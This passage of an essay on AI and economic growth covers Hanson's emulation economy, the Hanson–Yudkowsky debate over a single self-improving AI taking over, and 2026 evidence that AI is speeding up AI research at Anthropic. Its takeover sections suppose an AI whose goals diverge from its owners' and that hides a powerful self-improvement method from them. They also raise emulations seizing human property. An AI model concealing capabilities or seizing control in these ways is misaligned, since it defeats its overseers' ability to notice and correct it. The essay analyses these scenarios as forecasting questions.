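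Caplan thought humans in the world Hanson describes would be "fabulously wealthy" shareholders, but he doubted that they could keep their wealth. Hanson expects ems to respect human property because they would rely on the same legal and financial systems. But ems would run so fast that they would live through millennia in one human year. Caplan calculated that if each em generation had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance in a single human year would be about 40 percent, which implies about a hundred generations in that year. He did not expect ems to seize the property, because owners would choose to copy docile workaholics. Choosing such ems would also undermine much of Hanson's book, which predicts how ems will behave from how ordinary people do.

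Another reader asked what the ems would produce every month, and for whom. Hanson answered in the comments that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to survive, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling and buildings. An economy could in principle double every month this way while the retired humans hardly noticed any new goods.

### AI without emulation

Nobody has emulated a human brain. The AI systems that now write software and prove theorems are instead neural networks that learned from enormous amounts of data, much of it human writing. Two of the alternatives that Hanson put aside in 2008 now look better than the one he chose, because computing power did turn out to be a critical limit and machines did learn by reading.

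Hanson's economics holds up better than his engineering forecast because it doesn't depend on how the machines work inside. A company can also copy trained networks cheaply without understanding how they work, which is the most useful economic feature of brain emulations.

Neural networks have less even abilities than brain emulations (ems). A network can be far better than most people at programming and still be unable to run a building site. Automation then takes over one kind of work after another, and may never reach a point where it replaces many kinds at once. In October 2011 Hanson described automation as slowly chipping away at human jobs, with no sign of sudden mass replacement. He remarked that Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, did less well at other game shows. Martin Ford, with whom he was discussing automation, replied that most people don't do a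 different game show either.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, published in the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, the economist Charles Jones examines what happens to growth when some tasks are not automated. He uses a "weak links" model, in which every task is necessary and the least productive ones hold back the rest. Anthropic, the AI company, approached Jones about a job when the essay was already in proofs, and he has been on leave from Stanford as a paid Anthropic employee since 30 June. As evidence of how fast AI is improving, he notes that in 2020 the best model succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person nine seconds. By mid-2026, the best model had the same success rate on tasks that take a person 12 hours.

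In the simplest version of the model, there is one task that is easy to automate and one that is hard, and output is

$$Y = \left(\frac{a}{X_{\text{easy}}} + \frac{b}{X_{\text{hard}}}\right)^{-1},$$

where each $X$ is the amount of a task that gets done, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. If machines make $X_{\text{easy}}$ infinite, the first term vanishes and the hard task alone limits output. Output rises by a factor of $1/(1-s)$, where $s$ is the share of income that the easy task earned beforehand. If machines could do an unlimited amount of work that now earns 30 percent of income, output would rise by 43 percent and then stop. Jones illustrates this with his own profession. A desktop computer is now almost 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the 1970s, but economists are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide what to calculate.

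With Hanson's figure of two-thirds for labor's share, the formula implies that unlimited free labor would triple output once. If output doubled every two weeks, tripling would take about 22 days. For output to keep growing, the machine workers would also have to multiply the inputs that make up the remaining third. Hanson assumes they can, since most of those inputs are produced by labor. Caplan's bottlenecks are reasons to think they can't, or not quickly.

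Estimates of how long the weak links will last vary widely, even among people who accept the model. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) found that machine productivity on individual tasks has historically grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than worker productivity. By Coey's account, their figures show output only 4 percent higher by 2040, with an explosion perhaps detectable sometime after 2100. Their fastest scenario has growth reaching 13 percent by 2040. In a reply, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger who heard Jones speak expects at least 30 percent by then because automation will come sooner.

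Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports a model in which growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI does only 30 percent of tasks. This need not contradict Jones, because a one-time gain of 43 percent spread over two years is also growth of about 20 percent a year. For the next decade, the speed of automation may matter more than the choice of model. Whether growth stays high after that depends on the weak links.

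Jones has since helped write a much more dramatic scenario, one of three possible paths to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). In this extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, growth reaches 15 percent a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. That fall is broadly in line with Hanson's argument, but total pay would still rise if output grew by more than a third.

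In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas consider growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline for advanced economies. They accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. They also accept the logic of Hanson's mechanism, and show that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labor. But for that to happen, several conditions must hold at once. Automation has to be fast, reach the whole economy and speed up research. Consumers must keep spending on what machines produce, instead of shifting to things that still need people or scarce materials. Firms need customers and reasons to invest, and AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much value.

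One of Hanson's readers asked who would buy what the ems produced, and Hanson answered that the ems would be their own customers. Today's AI systems have no wages to spend, although the companies that run them buy chips and power on a huge scale. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), a blog post from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, makes a complaint similar to the reader's, that studies of AI and productivity rarely address what the extra output will be for.

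The growth rate in Moll and Imas's baseline would be a large change for the United States, where income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. But it would not be a singularity in Hanson's sense, because it is close to the rate at which he says the industrial world already grows.

Moll has bet $40,000 on his view. His side wins unless inflation-adjusted American output per person grows by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033 (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). He and a partner together put up $240,000 against $60,000 from three opponents, including the philosopher William MacAskill. At those odds, the opponents make money on average if the chance of such a year is above 20 percent.

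## Whether one AI could overtake the world

Hanson's forecasts about growth and wages assume that many firms and machines would grow together. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought a single AI could improve itself until it was far more capable than everything else on Earth. They argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. According to the Alignment Forum's page on the debate, they argued again in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, five months after the EconTalk interview.

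Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machine intelligence to change the world enormously, but they disagreed about whether the change would be local, starting with one machine or team. Yudkowsky expected a local jump that took "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". If he is right, the goals of one AI could determine what happens to everybody. If thousands of AIs develop together, as Hanson expected, rivals, customers and courts can restrain each of them, much as they restrain companies now.

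### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that thinks it has found a set of tools that can improve one another almost without limit. Some tools do help to improve others. A better lathe, for example, cuts better gears, which go into the next lathe. When such loops are short and strong, a whole set of tools can improve quickly, though the burst usually runs out. UberTool sells a few minor patents, keeps the main improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

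The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse they had ever seen. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier than almost anyone, and he had a skilled team working to improve its own tools. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

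Hanson and Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons from this. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools need "thousands of small insights" that normally come from a large community of builders and users. Similarly, he thought a mind's abilities come mostly from how much it knows, and that no single clever design can replace that knowledge. He admired the people building Cyc, the database of common-sense facts, for taking this seriously.

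If progress comes in many small pieces, a team working alone has to find nearly all of them, while its competitors can buy, license or copy from each other. Hanson listed 15 factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. A lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when earlier wins make later ones easier. It shrinks when information leaks, and when firms depend on each other for supplies, because the winner's suppliers also gain.

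Hanson thought past jumps in growth suggested that advances increasingly spread to competitors. The first living things on Earth apparently left no trace of any competitor, and humans displaced their closest rivals. The shifts to farming and industry were much less one-sided, which Hanson attributed mainly to information having become easier to copy. He could not recall a small team ever gaining sudden power through tools that rapidly improved one another.

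### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added several of his own. The most important was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He said recursivity and cumulative advantage together explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term "recursivity".

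In Yudkowsky's view, Engelbart's loop left out the part that mattered, the human brain. The mouse saved time on editing and searching, but it did not improve the brains that did the thinking. If a tool makes a tenth of the work instantaneous, the other nine tenths take as long as before. An AI that redesigns itself improves the thinking too, so much less of the work, or none of it, stays at the old speed.

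He compared the possible result to a nuclear chain reaction, in which everything depends on how many new neutrons each neutron leads to. The same arithmetic applies to improvements. Suppose an AI makes itself 1 percent better, and this helps it find a further gain $r$ times as large, and so on. The gains add up to

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

percent when $r$ is below one. At $r = 0.5$ the total is 2 percent and at $r = 0.9$ it is 10 percent, but at $r = 1.01$ there is no limit. Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving system would therefore either fizzle out or explode. Steady growth in between would require returns that diminish at just the right rate.

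His main evidence that large gains might be possible came from evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet humans have been to the moon. Evolution produced this difference through modest alterations, without any understanding of the brain's design. A mind that understood its own design might find other alterations with effects as large. He thought economic history could not rule this out, because roughly the same human brain had done the work throughout. Extrapolating from that history assumes that the mind doing the inventing stays the same, but a self-improving AI would alter its own design.

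Hanson read the evidence about apes differently. He thought humans pulled ahead because they could learn from one another, so useful discoveries accumulated. On that reading, the crucial change in the brain was the one that made sharing possible, and it has already happened. This plausibly explains why people with modern brains hunted and gathered for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed. It doesn't rule out that some other change to a mind could matter as much.

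Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether an advanced AI would need to trade. A firm that needs chips, power and parts from others shares its gains by paying for them. Yudkowsky thought an advanced AI might invent molecular manufacturing, which would let it make nearly everything itself. Hanson regarded this as another instance of a recurring dream of self-sufficiency, at odds with an economy in which almost everything depends on specialists elsewhere.

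The audience at Jane Street was also divided. It favored Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterward.

### A sudden lead from emulations

Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the 2008 exchange, argued that brain emulation, Hanson's preferred technology, could produce a local takeover. Building the first working emulation would take a large team of excellent researchers. Once it worked, the project could scan its best people and run many copies of them at high speed. The copies would already know how to improve emulations. Better software would let the same computers run more copies, or faster ones, and those could improve the software again.

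A takeover would require only a project that preferred using its emulations to selling them, not an alien mind or a brilliant theory of intelligence. Hanson agreed that the first team could gain a large advantage, particularly if the cell models were the last piece to arrive. But he expected several teams to be close behind, and he thought the leader would earn more by selling emulations to the rest of the economy than by hoarding them. Whether he is right depends on how long the lead lasts. A company that expects rivals to catch up next month has good reason to sell now, but a company two years ahead, or a government that fears its enemies, might not.

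### After deep learning

In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Within three days it was better than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Yudkowsky thought this counted against Hanson, since a fairly simple learning method had quickly overtaken centuries of human knowledge. He admitted that he had not expected such speed, writing that "reality held a more extreme position than I did". Hanson answered that Go is one narrow problem, and that success at it is little evidence of whether a simple design can master everything people do.

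Later AI systems don't fit either man's picture very well. Language models use a simple general method, but much of what they know comes from human writing, which fits Hanson's idea that capable minds are full of content. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of method and data. They took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

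This favors Hanson, though perhaps by less than one would conclude from the numbers. Choosing and cleaning text also takes insight, and their largest runs were tiny compared with those of leading companies. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some improvements to a model's design help much more at large scale, so a small test would understate their benefit. Davidson thinks such improvements also count slightly against an explosion driven by software alone, because their full benefit arrives only with more computing power.

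Hanson's view hardly changed in his later writing. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), he asked whether advances in AI come in bigger lumps than advances in other fields. He used citations as a rough test, because if a field depended on a few huge breakthroughs, a few papers should receive nearly all its citations. He found no sign that AI was unusual. In *Foom Update* (2022), he again described the scenario, in which one weak and fully controlled system comes to exceed all other people and computers combined within days or weeks. He added that people have usually had to see a powerful tool before they could work out how to control it.

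By 2023 Hanson put the chance of Yudkowsky's scenario at under 1 percent. He argued that it required an AI to find a way to improve itself that vastly outdid everyone else's methods, the method to keep working over a huge range, the owners to fail to notice, and the AI's goals to come to differ sharply from what the owners wanted. Multiplying the probabilities of many unlikely conditions gives a small number, but these conditions are not independent, since an AI that found a very powerful method would also be better at hiding it. Somebody worried about concentration of power should also care about a weaker version, in which the owners notice everything and keep the advantage for themselves.

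### AI that speeds up AI research

The loop that Yudkowsky described now partly exists. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, with Claude writing much of it. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

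A better measure is how fast the models themselves improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Its staff held about 15 interviews and examined test scores for unreleased models, training records, computing budgets and staffing. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Their evidence included Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

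The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that other reasonable assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR found most of these assumptions fit about equally well. The evidence is also strongest for tasks with clear answers, which are only part of research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

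METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, by its own subjective estimate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much help this implies. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. A model's ability depends on the computing power that trains it, $C$, and on how much the algorithms get out of each unit, $M$. Their product is called effective compute, and its growth rate is the sum of the two growth rates:

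$$g = g_M + g_C.$$

If algorithms and computing power each supplied half of past growth, and only algorithms speed up, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total growth to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In the simple case where the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labor, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labor. Cotra allowed for the easiest ideas having already been found, and guessed that AI was multiplying the researchers' labor by about ten. In informal emoji polls, Anthropic staff put their own speedup at about 12.

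Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objected that a company whose researchers can suddenly test more ideas will also buy more computers to test them on. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but experiments have a separate budget. Once Tadepalli allowed for growth in computing power for experiments, AI's share of the acceleration fell below half. Both estimates depend on a formula for how labor and experiments combine, which nobody has measured well.

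Even the lower share would be a large effect, and it weakens one of Hanson's arguments. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. These ideas are the thousands of small insights that Hanson thought only a large community could supply, and Engelbart could not hire such a community. A company that can run a great many AI researchers may be able to supply them internally, so progress could come in tiny steps and still happen within one company.

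It is much less clear that the loop feeds on itself strongly enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. So far the pace has doubled over about a year, with hundreds of people and huge data centers doing much of the work, whereas Yudkowsky had in mind a machine that would leave everyone behind in weeks.

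### How far ahead the leader is

A faster pace at one company does not by itself show that its lead is widening. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration dropped to 1.4 times. The rest of the industry may be speeding up less, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two other explanations from METR. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

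In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers an explanation that would support Hanson's view. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models kept improving at their earlier rate until late 2025, then sped up by about the same amount. Perhaps Anthropic was adopting a method that OpenAI had used first. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the industry-wide acceleration to April 2024, when AI agents could do little research. If nostalgebraist is right, METR credited AI with some progress that actually came from one company copying another. This explanation would fit late 2025 best, when METR thought other causes had played a large role. It is less able to explain why progress stayed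 fast through 2026.

OpenAI has also sped up again. It published how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of its own code before any reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that their prediction error had fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as in the four years before. Two companies accelerating within months of each other is good evidence that AI progress is getting faster, and some evidence against a single runaway project.

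Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that this error, called pretraining loss, measures how well a raw model compresses text. It therefore doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds later and can't be used to rank the finished systems. Kaplan also reports that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in ability, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, less than outsiders had typically estimated.

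That makes a lead easier to lose in one way, because a competitor can copy an algorithm much faster than it can build a data center. But a company can keep an algorithm secret. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes that its rivals could use what it knows and that it can keep that knowledge from them, at least for a while. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and only a few companies can afford much of it. The most likely kind of concentration may therefore be a small group of rich firms, which differs from both Yudkowsky's lone machine and the broad sharing that Hanson described.

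For now, the lead still passes from one company to another. OpenAI held it after 2024, and Anthropic holds it in late 2026, with Google close behind. The best downloadable models are some months behind these three. The gap may be larger than it appears from public releases, since companies use their newest models internally first. Mowshowitz notes that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate of its acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

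A lead of a few months matters more when growth is faster. If two developers grow at the same rate and one is three months ahead, its advantage depends on how many times a developer doubles in those three months.

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage from a three-month lead |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 2 weeks | about 90 times |
| 1 week | about 8,000 times |

This is a problem for Hanson, whose growth forecast is the third row. If the whole economy doubled every two weeks and imitation still took three months, whoever started first would be about 90 times as large as the next, even without a secret method or an unusual mind. His two forecasts are consistent only if copying speeds up about as much as growth does. Copying has sped up before. Farming took thousands of years to cross Europe, while industry spread from Britain to much of the continent within a century.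 AI could also help followers reproduce a rival's result from a few hints, but they would need chips to run it on, and a new chip factory takes years to build.
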